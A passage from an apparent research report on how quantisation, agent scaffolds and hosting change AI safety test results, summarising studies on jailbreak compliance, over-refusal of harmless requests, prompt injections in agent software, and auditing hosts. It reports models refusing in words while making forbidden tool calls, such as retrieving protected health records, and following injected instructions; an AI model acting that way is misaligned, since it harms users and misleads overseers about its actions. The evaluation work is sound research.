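A changed answer is therefore weak evidence that quantisation has made a model more or less safe. Even if the refusal rate is unchanged, the model may now answer a request it used to refuse and refuse a different one instead, which matters to an operator worried about the first request.

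### Fewer harmful answers and more false alarms

Kaya found a real shift in Llama-3.2-3B with a different kind of prompt, the jailbreak, which disguises a request to get past a model's refusals. The original model complied with 45.0% of 400 jailbreaks and the 4-bit copy with 34.8%, a difference of −10.3 pp (95% confidence interval −14.0 to −6.2). Fifty-four prompts worked only on the original and 13 only on the copy. The 8-bit copy differed from the original by only −1.3 pp, and its interval included zero.

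Kaya first noticed the effect on 200 other jailbreaks and kept these 400 aside to confirm it. This precaution was sensible because a second model, Qwen3-4B, complied 10 percentage points more often at 4 bits on the first 200 prompts but only 3.8 points more often on the 400 new ones. The smaller increase was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

The 4-bit Llama's lower compliance rate doesn't mean it is better at recognising harm, because it also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak (15.2%, compared with 9.5% for the original). Kaya had not planned this comparison of 210 prompts in advance, so it is weaker evidence. On 250 harmless requests in ordinary language, the refusal rate hardly changed. A hearing test with a stricter cut-off would likewise catch more people with hearing loss and refer more people without it.

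*Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention* (2026) reports a similar trade-off on questions about social groups. Of 50 quantised configurations in the study, 26 gave fewer biased answers than the original models, but 20 of those also declined to answer too often.

Quantisation doesn't always make models more cautious. In a different test, Kaya's third model, Qwen2.5-3B, gave more harmful answers at 4 bits than in its original form.

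### Size and pattern of the rounding error

These shifts might be each model's reaction to any disturbance of its weights. Kaya tested this on Llama-3.2-3B with matched perturbations, which change the weights by the same amount as quantisation but in other ways. One version reversed every rounding error. In the earlier example, quantisation lowers a weight of 0.234 to 0.2, so the reversed version would raise it to 0.268. Three versions shuffled the errors within each group of weights, and three replaced them with random noise of the same size.

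The six shuffled and random versions changed compliance by −7.3 to +6.5 pp, with an average of −1.1 pp. The reversed version raised compliance by 3.7 pp, though its interval just included zero. Doubling the real errors increased the drop in compliance from 10.3 to 17.8 pp, and halving them reduced it to 5.8 pp. The direction of the shift therefore seems to depend mainly on the specific pattern of the errors. But six versions is a small sample, and the three shuffled ones alone averaged −4.8 pp, so some of the drop may be a general reaction to disturbance.

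Kaya also measured likelihood, a common check on quantised models, as the probability that a copy assigns to the original model's answers to harmless prompts. The table compares versions of Llama-3.2-3B on the 400 jailbreaks. AWQ, GPTQ, MXFP4 and Q4_K_M are other methods of rounding weights to about 4 bits.

| Version | Bits per weight | Average drop in probability per token | Change in compliance |
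|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 8.5 | 0.0% | −1.3 pp |
| Main 4-bit format | 4.5 | 3.7% | −10.3 pp |
| AWQ | 4.5 | 3.1% | +1.0 pp |
| GPTQ | 4.5 | 4.2% | −5.2 pp |
| MXFP4 | 4.25 | 6.7% | −16.0 pp |
| Q4_K_M | 5.0 | Not comparable | +2.5 pp |
| Main format with half the error | 16 | 0.5% | −5.8 pp |

The main format and AWQ use the same number of bits and have almost the same likelihood, but their compliance rates differ by 11 pp. The version with half the error would probably pass any likelihood check, yet it complied significantly less often than the original. Q4_K_M caused no detectable shift, although its interval reaches +6.0 pp, beyond Kaya's equivalence margin of 5 pp.

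The exact figures depend on the judge, which was itself a 4-bit model and missed many harmful answers when Kaya compared it with human labels in another test. With a second judge model, the drop for the main 4-bit format was smaller, at 7.2 percentage points.

### Quality and accuracy scores

Developers often check that a quantised model still writes well and answers questions correctly. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) examined 51 combinations of model and format, using six models with up to about 7 billion weights. In ten combinations, text quality improved or fell by less than 3 points while the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 11 to 68 percentage points. The worst case was a GPTQ build of a Llama model with 1 billion weights, whose quality score rose by 8.5 points while its refusal rate fell by 68 percentage points. Every pairing of a quality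 measure with a safety measure was positively correlated in some models and negatively in others, so a developer could not use a general formula to estimate the change in safety from the change in quality.

Kadadekar and Kaya agree about Q4_K_M, which changed refusal rates by less than 3 pp in all six of Kadadekar's models when a judge model scored the refusals. They disagree about Llama-3.2-3B, which Kadadekar found refused 23 pp less often with AWQ and 21 pp less often with GPTQ. Kaya found almost no change with AWQ and *lower* compliance with GPTQ. They used different prompts and made the builds with different software, and either difference could explain the disagreement. The names of the model and quantisation method therefore aren't enough to predict even the direction of the change.

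Accuracy, like text quality, is a poor guide to whether a quantized model still refuses harmful requests. In *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks*, Twagirayezu and Mitra (2026) gave 450 harmful medical requests to five models with 7 to 8 billion weights. At 4 bits, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on medical exam questions fell by less than 1 percentage point, but its refusal rate fell from 37.3% to 30.7%. At 8 bits, refusals were almost unchanged.

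Twagirayezu and Mitra describe this drop as 17.8%, relative to the original rate. The absolute drop is 6.6 percentage points, or about 30 requests. They also write that the 4-bit model complies with about one in six of the requests the original refused, but that doesn't follow from a net loss of 30 refusals, because the model might have lost 60 and gained 30. The choice of model affected refusal rates much more than the precision did, since rates at full precision ranged from 10.2% to 74.9%.

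Lowering a model's numerical precision can affect some safety measures more than others. Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026), in *Jagged Robustness*, ran several tests on Qwen3-4B with 300 prompts each. At 4 bits, the model's compliance with requests to deceive someone rose from 42.7% to 53.7%, and its compliance with other harmful requests rose from 14.7% to 19.0%. Its score on a test of truthfulness barely changed.

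The rise of 11 percentage points (pp) in deception is probably real, but the 4.3 pp rise in harmful compliance could be chance. The 8-bit version, a rough control, also showed a 4.3 pp rise in deception. In a smaller model from the same family, harmful compliance apparently rose by 21 pp at 4 bits, but 42% of its answers had become repetitive. Agnihotri and colleagues describe a request for an insult that the model answered by repeating the same few words. If the judge counts such answers as compliance, the rate rises even though the user gets nothing harmful.

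Ferrara tested larger models, with 27 and 31 billion weights, by asking them to continue articles that opened with a stereotype. The share of answers that challenged, corrected or declined the stereotype stayed within 5 pp of the original at 4.0 bits per weight and above, but fell by 25 to 54 pp at 2.8 bits and below. Some of these low-bit builds mostly repeated the prompt. Two others kept writing and lost about 28 pp each, while their scores on standard refusal and multiple-choice bias tests worsened by only 3 to 8 pp. One of the 28 pp losses was only 10 pp when a second judge model scored the answers. Even a direct safety test can miss a large change in a behaviour it doesn't cover.

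### Testing each build

Bits per weight, likelihood and capability scores can reveal a broken build, but none can replace a safety test of that build. Eight bits is the safer choice on this evidence, since Kaya found no significant shift at 8 bits after correcting for multiple tests. At about 4 bits, some builds matched their originals and others didn't, and none of these measures reliably distinguishes between them.

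Testing a build is in one respect easier than calibrating a phone, because every copy of an AI model file contains exactly the same rounding errors, while phones of the same model differ from each other by several decibels. A single careful test can therefore reveal how those errors shift the AI's behavior for everyone who downloads the file. The test doesn't cover variation between machines or the effects of other layers of the deployment stack, such as scaffolds.

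The test needs to be fairly large. In Kaya's jailbreak test, about one result in six changed between the original and the 4-bit copy. At that rate, testers need about 1,600 paired prompts to measure the shift to within 2 percentage points, while 400 would measure it only to within 4.

Some developers already test each build. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results for the language model Beam at three precisions. Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests at 16 bits, 89.7% at 8 bits and 88.5% at 4 bits. It complied with 81.5%, 81.6% and 82.1% of harmless requests, in the same order. These results show no sign of the false alarms that Kaya found in Llama-3.2-3B.

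Most of the models that shifted at 4 bits have fewer than 10 billion weights. Ferrara's larger models were stable at that precision, but they were tested for stereotypes, which is weak evidence about jailbreaks. Much larger models may tolerate rounding better, and running the same paired test on them would show whether they do.

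## Experiments on AI models: agent software, tools and answer format

A scaffold changes the text a model reads and what happens to its answers but, unlike quantisation, leaves the model's weights unchanged. Developers mostly measure safety with direct calls, in which a tester sends one question and scores the reply. But a company that uses the model may use a scaffold that splits up each task, gives the model tools or makes it check its own work.

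In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested whether scores from direct calls still hold when a model runs inside a scaffold. Six models from six companies answered largely the same 2,617 questions by direct call and through three scaffolds, producing 60,112 scored responses. Gringras published the main hypotheses and an equivalence margin of 2 percentage points before collecting the data.

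### Three scaffolds and four benchmarks

The simplest scaffold, ReAct, lets the model alternate between reasoning and using tools. The critic scaffold has the same model review its first answer under a different system prompt and revise it once if necessary. Map-reduce has the model break a question into sub-questions, answer each one in a separate call and combine the results.

The questions came from four benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions. BBQ tests for social stereotypes, and TruthfulQA tests for common misconceptions. In a sycophancy benchmark, the user reveals their own opinion before asking for the model's, and the model passes if it doesn't simply agree. These three are multiple choice. The fourth benchmark combines XSTest and OR-Bench, and has 375 harmless requests that the model should answer and 125 harmful ones it should refuse.

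The table gives the change in the share of safe answers compared with direct calls, in percentage points.

| Benchmark | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | −0.2 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| TruthfulQA | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.3 |
| Sycophancy | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |
| All four | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |

Across all four benchmarks, 75.9% of the answers to direct calls were safe. That share fell by 0.8 pp with ReAct and by the same amount with the critic. Both drops are statistically significant, but their 90% confidence intervals lie well within the margin, so both scaffolds count as equivalent to direct calls on this pooled measure. Map-reduce does not count as equivalent, since it lowered the share by 7.3 pp (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 8.1), or about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

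The ReAct result provides little evidence about agents that search the web or edit files. Gringras gave the model only a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search of the question itself, and the model used a tool in about a quarter of the runs. The other runs were close to a direct call with a longer prompt.

For the critic, the pooled figure combines a large loss on BBQ with gains on TruthfulQA and sycophancy. The loss came from questions whose passage contains the answer, where accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9%. The critic's instructions seem to be the cause. In a follow-up experiment, Gringras compared chains of four calls that differed only in how insistently they told the model to look for bias. The mildest instructions changed BBQ accuracy by less than 4 pp in every model. The most insistent lowered it by 2.3 pp (Claude Opus 4.6) to 22.0 pp (Mistral Large 2), and models more often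 answered that the passage didn't contain the answer when it did. Kaya's 4-bit Llama showed a similar trade-off between jailbreaks and harmless requests.

Gringras built the testing software mainly with the help of Opus 4.6, one of the six models under test. Excluding Opus's scores shrinks the drop for map-reduce to 5.6 percentage points, but the drop remains highly significant. This doesn't remove every possible bias, since the prompts and the rules for reading answers may still suit some models better than others. Someone would have to repeat the study with independently written software to find out whether they do.

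### How map-reduce loses the answer options

Take a question in the style of BBQ with the options (A) Robert, (B) Not answerable and (C) Margaret. Suppose the passage says only that Robert and Margaret both took a computer course, and the question asks who found it difficult. The correct answer is B. Map-reduce handles the question in three steps:

1. The model receives the passage, the question and the options, and writes sub-questions. One might be "What do we know about each person?" and another "Who found the course difficult?"
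2. Each sub-question goes to a separate worker call, which sees neither the options nor, unless the sub-question repeats it, the passage. Nothing tells the worker that "not answerable" is an acceptable reply, so it may guess "probably Margaret".
3. A final call receives the original question with its options, together with the workers' replies, and picks a letter. If it relies on the guess, it picks C, and the test records a biased answer.

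Gringras traced 150 map-reduce runs to see where the options went. Not every question had options, so they appeared in 75 of the 150 inputs to the first step. They appeared in only 8 of the 423 inputs to the workers, while keywords from the system prompt reached every worker.

Gringras then added the options to each worker's prompt, with a note to consider them, and repeated the test on 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA.

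| Model | Safe answers, direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 |

Opus regained 91% of its loss and Llama 4 regained none. The note may also have helped, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the missing options. A small test of LangChain, a widely used framework for building agents, suggests that scaffold design matters too. In LangChain's version of map-reduce, the workers also see the original question. On 50 BBQ questions, DeepSeek lost 4 percentage points with that version and 28 with Gringras's.

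Much of the 7.3 pp drop therefore probably comes from the test itself. Ordinary questions to a chatbot don't come with a list of options that could be lost. But missing options can't explain the changes on XSTest and OR-Bench, which aren't multiple-choice. Map-reduce improved the combined score on these tests partly because GPT-5.2 refused fewer harmless requests (37.1%, down from 57.1%). Llama 4 also refused fewer harmful requests (83.2%, down from 94.4%), and that change would affect users of such a system.

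### Answer format and scoring

The missing options led Gringras to test the effect of format directly. Five models answered 220 questions twice, once as multiple choice and once in their own words. When the models used their own words, safe answers rose from 33.7% to 53.3% on sycophancy, from 94.3% to 99.2% on BBQ and from 79.3% to 85.0% on TruthfulQA, but correct answers on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 85.4% to 76.2%. One reason for the fall may be that a model can sometimes find the right option by ruling out the others, a weakness of multiple-choice tests that *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) also describes.

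The model was the same in both formats, but the scoring was not. A program compared multiple-choice letters with an answer key, while a judge model read the open answers. The measured gap therefore has two parts:

format gap = change in the model's answers + difference in scoring error

Suppose a model gives safe answers to 80% of the questions in both the multiple-choice and open-ended formats. If the program scores the multiple-choice letters perfectly but the judge marks a quarter of the unsafe open-ended answers as safe, the open-ended score will be 85%. The test will then show a gap of 5 percentage points even though the model behaves identically in both formats.

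It is unknown how much of the real gaps comes from scoring. An AI audit of 30 open BBQ answers found no lenient judgements, but the sample was small, and Gringras considers blinded rescoring by people a stronger check. The format affected the models' ranking as well as their scores. GPT-5.2 was the least sycophantic in multiple choice (scoring 57.1% against 42.1% for Opus), while Opus was the least sycophantic in open answers (75.0% against 60.0% for GPT-5.2).

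Scoring errors can be much larger than 5 pp. In a side test of two agent frameworks, the scoring program looked for a single capital letter and sometimes mistook the "I" in "I can determine that" for an answer. The frameworks appeared 48 pp apart on a set of factual questions, but the gap was 15 pp after Gringras fixed the program. Gringras also rescored five secondary findings, replacing the judge model with a program that detects refusals by keywords, and only one finding stayed much the same. The judge model is also imperfect. When GPT-5.2 rescored a sample of the answers, its scores matched the originals closely on BBQ and TruthfulQA but only moderately on refusals.

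*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) argues that scores on WMDP, a multiple-choice test about biological, chemical and computer weapons, can measure what a model knows without showing whether it would refuse an open request for the same information. The paper cites an experiment in which 14 models consistently refused harmful requests but answered the same requests when they were rewritten as multiple-choice questions. A model with a high WMDP score may therefore still refuse such requests in a chat, and a low score doesn't show whether a model would refuse them.

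### Opposite effects behind a small average

Gringras also scored each answer as 1 if it was safe and 0 if it wasn't, then calculated how much of the variance each factor explained. The choice of benchmark explained 15.1%, the model 1.5% and the scaffold 0.5%. The benchmark figure mostly reflects differences in difficulty, since direct calls gave 90.8% safe answers on BBQ and 33.8% on sycophancy.

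The 0.5% doesn't mean that scaffolds hardly matter, because it counts only a scaffold's average effect. If a scaffold makes one model safer and another less safe by the same amount, its average effect is zero. On the sycophancy benchmark, map-reduce came close to this:

| Model | Non-sycophantic answers, direct | Map-reduce | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 pp |
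| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 pp |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 pp |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 pp |
| Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 pp |

The changes average about 9 percentage points in size, but they go in both directions and nearly cancel out. Map-reduce also made the models more alike. Opus was more than four times as likely as Llama 4 to resist the user's opinion in a direct call, but the two were within 3 percentage points of each other under map-reduce.

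The sub-questions may explain this. When they repeated the user's politics, values or opinions, the final answer was sycophantic 74.6% of the time, compared with 60.3% otherwise. Half of Opus's sets of sub-questions included such repetition, but only a quarter of Llama 4's did. Gringras looked for this correlation after seeing the results, and the final call receives the user's opinion anyway, so the cause remains uncertain.

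If the effect of a scaffold depends so much on the model and the benchmark, a single safety score that averages over all of them may not be reliable. Gringras tested this with a generalisability coefficient, which estimates whether differences between the models' average scores would persist with other benchmarks and scaffolds:

G = V(models) / (V(models) + V(error))

V(models) is the variance of the lasting differences between models, and V(error) is the variance from the particular choice of benchmarks and scaffolds. If G is 1, the differences are entirely stable, and if it is 0, we can't tell from the average which model is safer in general.

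For the five models with complete data, G was 0.251. Gringras puts V(models) at about 0.00069, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 2.6 percentage points. Together, these figures imply an error of about 4.5 points in each model's average, so a model's 3-point lead could easily disappear with a different set of benchmarks.

The 95% confidence interval for G runs from 0 to 0.879, so the average might be worthless or quite reliable, and five models are too few to tell. Gringras concludes that nobody should use such an average to decide whether to release a model, which seems right given this uncertainty.

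### Refusing in words and acting through tools

Bias, sycophancy and needless refusals are proxies for more serious risks, and Gringras did not test how scaffolds affect deception or assistance with cyberattacks. The four benchmarks also score only what a model writes, but an agent can take actions such as sending money or opening a patient's file.

In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) compared models' words with their actions. They wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, and tested five models with 7 to 70 billion weights. Each request came in three versions: an ordinary chat message, a request to a model with tools, and a more forceful request to a model with tools. They used fixed rules to identify forbidden tool calls, such as any call that asked for protected health information.

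The models refused 44% to 76% of the harmful requests in chat. Depending on the model, the ordinary tool version led to a forbidden call for 10% to 52% of the requests it had refused. Qwen3-14B, the worst case, refused about 289 of 384 harmful requests in chat but made a forbidden call for 150 of the refused requests when it had tools.

Command R 7B had the lowest share, 10%, but an agent that seldom acts will look safe on this measure. The model called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was forbidden. It also called tools for only 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama-3.1-70B.

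The tools may not account for the whole gap, because the prompts differed too. The chat version didn't mention tools, while the others asked the model to use a particular tool. The chat and tool versions also ran separately, so most of these cases show a model behaving differently on two occasions. But in some runs the model contradicted itself within a single reply. Gemma-3-27B declined to "quietly pull" a patient's full record without an access request, citing privacy, but in the same turn it called the tool that retrieves the record, with protected health information included.

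In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, for cases where the final message refused but the model had made a forbidden tool call. Even when the system prompt told the models to check that each action was authorised, this happened in 219 runs, about 5% of the harmful runs with that prompt. Some of these refusals may be partial successes, because the count would include a model that opened a confidential file and then declined to reveal its contents. A test of the text alone would still miss that the file had been opened.

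System prompts changed the models' actions considerably, but not always in the expected direction. Gupta and colleagues found that safety instructions reduced the share of refused requests that ended in a forbidden call from 25% to 3% for Gemma and from 63% to 39% for Qwen. Instructions that encouraged tool use raised that share from 25% to 49% for Mistral-7B but lowered it from 37% to 25% for Llama.

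Software outside the model can also stop a forbidden action. Cartagena and Teixeira tested a layer that blocked forbidden tool calls, and it reduced leaks of personal data in all six models. The models attempted these calls as often as before, so the improvement came from the layer, and a customer who left it out would lose that improvement.

### One safety fact, three interfaces

A model might make a forbidden call because it doesn't recognise the danger or because it does and acts anyway. *SameFact* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separated these causes with 300 pairs of situations that differ in a single fact. In one pair, an agent is about to send data to a recipient. The transfer rule covers that recipient in the safe version and excludes it in the unsafe one.

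The researchers presented each situation to six models in three ways. In the judgement version, the model outputs a decision to allow or block the action. In the checkpoint version, it acts as an agent but can only carry out the proposed action or stop. In the open version, it continues the task and can also take a different action. For each version, they measured sensitivity, or how much the unsafe fact changes the model's response. If a model blocks 70% of unsafe actions and 10% of safe ones, its sensitivity is 60 percentage points.

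All six models were most sensitive when judging and least sensitive when acting freely, but the size of the difference varied widely. Qwen3.8-27B's sensitivity fell from 73.2 pp as a judge to 68.0 pp at the checkpoint and 42.0 pp in the open version. GLM-4.7-Flash's fell from 58.8 pp to 36.1 pp and then 1.7 pp. As a judge, GLM blocked 59.4% of the unsafe actions, but as an agent it carried out 98.3% of them. A safety test that used GLM only as a judge would have missed nearly all of this unsafe behavior.

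In a further experiment, the researchers varied the wording and the available actions separately. Telling the model that it was at a checkpoint and that nothing would be carried out raised sensitivity in all six models, by 8.4 to 29.3 pp. Limiting the model to either taking the proposed action or stopping had no consistent effect. It raised sensitivity by 20.4 pp for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 13.1 pp for Qwen, but lowered it by 4.3 pp for Mistral and 6.3 pp for Gemma.

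These results cover only the model's first response, and no tool ran. The situations were mostly sound. Two people checked 120 of the pairs, and both approved 105 on every criterion. The main doubt was whether the "unsafe" fact really made the action unsafe.

### Ready-made agent software

Simple test scaffolds might exaggerate differences that better software would remove. *HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026) used three existing agent programs, OpenClaw, Hermes and Nanobot, which manage a model's tools, memory and permissions. In each of 128 cases, the agent had an ordinary task, and a file, message or web page it encountered on the way contained a malicious instruction. The researchers ran every case three times in a sealed environment, and another model judged whether the attack had succeeded.

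The choice of program greatly affected how often attacks succeeded. With GLM-5.2, they succeeded in 54.7% of runs on OpenClaw and 23.8% on Hermes. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, they succeeded in 54.0% on OpenClaw and 65.4% on Hermes. If tested only on OpenClaw, the two models would have looked equally safe. As in *SameFact*, recognising an attack gave limited protection. GLM identified a specific risk in 92.2% of its OpenClaw runs, but more than half of the attacks still succeeded.

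A finished product can also be safer than the version tested. According to *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026), OpenAI measured how often a model attacked computer systems outside its task, and found in preliminary experiments that the production software and system prompt could reduce the rate more than 100-fold. The figure applies only to that evaluation, but it suggests that testing without the production software can greatly overstate a danger as well as understate it.

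### Why a single correction fails

A correction for a phone or an earphone works for every listener, even if it differs by frequency, as it did for the earphones that Patel and colleagues used. For an AI model in a scaffold, the equivalent calculation has an extra term:

score in the scaffold = score in a direct call + average effect of the scaffold + effect specific to the model

A single correction per scaffold captures only the average effect across models. On the sycophancy benchmark, map-reduce changed scores by an average of +0.2 pp. Adding this to each model's direct score gives predictions of 49.2% for Opus, which is 17 pp too high, and 11.2% for Llama 4, which is nearly 19 pp too low.

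Taking the correction from one carefully tested model can be even worse. Moving GLM-5.2 from OpenClaw to Hermes cut the attack success rate by 30.9 percentage points. Applying the same correction to DeepSeek-V4-Pro gives a predicted rate of 23.1% on Hermes, but the actual rate was 65.4%. A company that relied on this correction would make its agent more vulnerable while expecting the move to make it much safer.

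An average correction works better when all the effects have the same sign, as with the checkpoint wording in *SameFact*. It would get the direction right, but it would still be too large for some models and too small for others. Finding the right correction for one model in one scaffold requires testing that combination, and that test already gives the score the correction was meant to predict.

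## Audits of AI services as users receive them

A company can test its own agent in the configuration it plans to run. But most people use AI through services that someone else configures, such as a chat app or an API endpoint. An outside auditor sees little more of these services than a customer does. The auditor sends text and receives text, usually with a model name and sometimes with the probabilities of a few likely tokens, but cannot see the weights, numerical precision, system prompt or filters.

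In the experiments on quantisation and scaffolds, researchers changed one layer of the deployment stack and held the rest fixed. An auditor who compares two endpoints compares all the layers at once:

measured difference = weights + precision + instructions + filters + serving software + chance

Suppose endpoint A refuses 90% of harmful prompts and endpoint B refuses 80%. Testing more prompts would reduce the effect of chance, but it wouldn't show how much each of the other five terms contributes to the remaining gap of 10 percentage points. B might run a 4-bit copy of the model, which could produce a gap this large, since one of Kaya's 4-bit builds changed compliance with jailbreaks by 16 percentage points. B might also lack a filter that A has, or use a system prompt that emphasizes helpfulness.

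### Open-weight models on different hosts

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and any company with enough chips can sell access to it. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) studied this market in the last quarter of 2025. They work for AI Ping, a service that listed 29 hosts at the time, 23 of which offered DeepSeek-V3.1. They argue that a customer buys a "service object", whose definition includes the model variant, the host, the interface protocol, the length of text it accepts, the price, the speed, the reliability and the time of measurement.

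Hosts' list prices varied less than their speed, text limits and error handling, so a customer could tell little about a service from its price. Customers also kept using older models, such as Qwen2.5-72B, after newer versions came out, and a safety test of the newest version doesn't cover the older ones. AI Ping routes requests between hosts, so it has an interest in showing that hosts differ. The researchers did not check whether the hosts ran identical weights or gave equally good answers.

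Other tests did find differences in the answers. In August 2025, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ran a test of competition mathematics problems 32 times on each of eleven hosts of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) reports scores of 93.3% on six of the hosts, 80.0% on Microsoft's Azure and 36.7% on CompactifAI, which sells compressed models.

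The test detected problems at both Azure and Amazon, but only the hosts could identify the causes. A Microsoft employee confirmed that an old version of the serving software had caused Azure's low score. It ignored the setting for how much the model should reason, so customers who asked for high effort got medium. An auditor could easily have blamed quantisation instead. Azure fixed the fault, and its score rose to 93.3% within days. Amazon scored 83.3% at first and 80.0% in the updated results, and Willison had found no explanation for its low scores.

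Artificial Analysis (2026) now compares hosts with its own installation of each model's official weights. On a test of tool use, some hosts of gpt-oss-120b scored 22%, compared with 37% for the reference installation. Some hosts of GLM-5.2 cut answers off before the model had finished reasoning, and the worst of them scored half the reference installation's score or less on hard science questions. Most hosts of DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the reference.

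The lowest-scoring hosts of gpt-oss-120b and GLM-5.2 produced about half as many tokens as the reference, which suggests that output limits or reduced reasoning lowered their scores.

Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* gives equal weight to tool use, hard reasoning and recall from long documents, so the overall index can hide a serious fault in one area. A host that scores 22% on tool use where the reference scores 37%, but matches it on the other two tests, still gets an index of 86%. Artificial Analysis also counts a host as matching when its result falls within the reference's 95% confidence interval, which doesn't by itself establish that the two are equivalent. None of the three tests measures refusals, which can change even when accuracy barely does.

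### Comparing a host's answers with a reference run

A host can also substitute a cheaper copy of a model without losing much accuracy, so some auditors examine the wording of the answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin named this approach model equality testing. The auditor collects answers to the same prompts from the host and from a trusted copy of the model, then checks whether the two sets differ more than chance would explain. Their test compares the answers character by character.

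Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, developed a version that needs only one answer per prompt from the host. It works like this:

1. The auditor runs the published weights on a trusted machine and chooses 100 ordinary prompts.
2. For each prompt, the auditor collects one answer from the host and 100 from the trusted copy, all at the same temperature and no longer than 30 tokens.
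3. At each point in an answer, the trusted copy ranks all possible next tokens from most to least probable. The answer's score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens it contains. For example, ranks of 1, 1, 3 and 1 give (0 + 0 + 1.10 + 0) / 4 = 0.27. Less probable wording gives a higher score.
4. The auditor finds the position of the host's answer among the 100 trusted answers. If it scores higher than 62 of them, its position is 0.62. A random number breaks any ties.
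5. The auditor repeats this for every prompt and checks whether the 100 positions are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

If the host runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to land anywhere among the trusted ones, so the positions should be evenly spread. If many of them are close to 1, the host's model chooses improbable words more often than it should. To measure the unevenness, the auditor sorts the *n* positions from smallest (r₁) to largest (rₙ) and calculates:

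ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ((2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ)²

With 100 prompts, the eleventh-smallest position should be about 0.105. The formula squares the gap between each expected and actual position and adds up the squares. At the usual 5% significance level, a difference counts as significant when ω² exceeds about 0.46, which corresponds to a typical gap of about 0.07.

Zhu and colleagues simulated hosts that secretly used a substitute for some of their answers. They varied the share of substituted answers from none to all and averaged the detection rates. When the substitute was a 4-bit copy, the average rate was between 39% and 64%, depending on the model. For 8-bit copies it was 5% to 13%. The test gives a false alarm 5% of the time, so a rate of 5% means it detected nothing. Hidden system prompts that encouraged harmful answers were much easier to detect, averaging 86% to 90%.

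The researchers also tested live hosts. Their test flagged Llama-3.2-3B in 96% of repeated trials on Nebius and 99% on Novita. When they ran the model themselves on a different type of chip, the rate was only 9%. Ordinary hardware differences therefore seem unlikely to explain the hosts' results, but the test can't show what the hosts had changed.

A clear statistical difference can also be harmless. The older character-by-character test flagged Mistral-7B on Hugging Face's service in every trial because the service left out a space at the start of each answer. When the researchers put the space back, the test flagged the model in 21% of trials.

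### Matching the random numbers

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) detects smaller changes by controlling the randomness in how a model chooses tokens. Above temperature zero, common serving software adds a random number to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. A starting value, the seed, determines these random numbers. An auditor's copy with the same weights, settings and seed should therefore choose nearly the same tokens as the host, and in the paper's tests more than 98% matched.

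For each mismatch, the auditor calculates how far the host's token scored below the auditor's top token. If the auditor's totals are 5.2 for "know" and 5.1 for "have", and the host wrote "have", the gap is 0.1 and rounding could explain it. A gap of 2 would be much more suspicious. The auditor averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with the average for set-ups known to run the model correctly.

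This method detected 4-bit quantisation almost perfectly within 300 tokens. It needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect a subtler change, in which the host stores the model's working memory of the conversation at 8 bits. A variant that compares the model's internal calculations needed two tokens to detect 4-bit quantisation, but requires the host to record and send extra data.

Hosts would have to disclose how they generate the random numbers and let customers set the seed. At temperature zero there is no randomness to match, so auditors can already use the method on hosts of open-weight models. But a dishonest host could run the correct model at temperature zero and a cheaper one at other temperatures.

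Auditors also have to decide how much variation to allow. With one model, a widely used software library differed from the researchers' usual serving software about as much as the 8-bit memory did. Karvonen and colleagues left the library out of their main set of acceptable configurations, but someone who relies on it might reasonably have included it.

These methods test the equipment rather than the result that matters to the user, much like checking an audiometer's earphone on an ear simulator. Suppose two hosts run identical weights, but only one has a filter that blocks harmful requests. The filter never acts on the 100 ordinary prompts, so both hosts pass the rank-based test, although the one without the filter answers many more harmful requests. With its 30-token limit, the test would also miss a fault that appears only in long answers. Both methods require the weights, so outsiders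 can't apply them to closed models such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

### ChatGPT's chat window and developer access

Auditors of closed models have no reference copy, but they can compare different ways of accessing the models. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 through ChatGPT's chat interface and through the corresponding developer endpoints. OpenAI's documentation presents these endpoints as a way to evaluate the models in ChatGPT.

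The researchers ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, 14 for each combination of model and route. Another AI model played a trusting user drawn to conspiracy theories or delusional ideas. Two research assistants checked every reply for four harmful behaviours, such as reinforcing a delusion, and four protective ones, such as suggesting outside help. They rated each instance from 1 to 3, and the table shows the average total per turn.

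| Model and behaviour | Developer endpoint | Chat interface |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, harmful | 12.70 | 7.40 |
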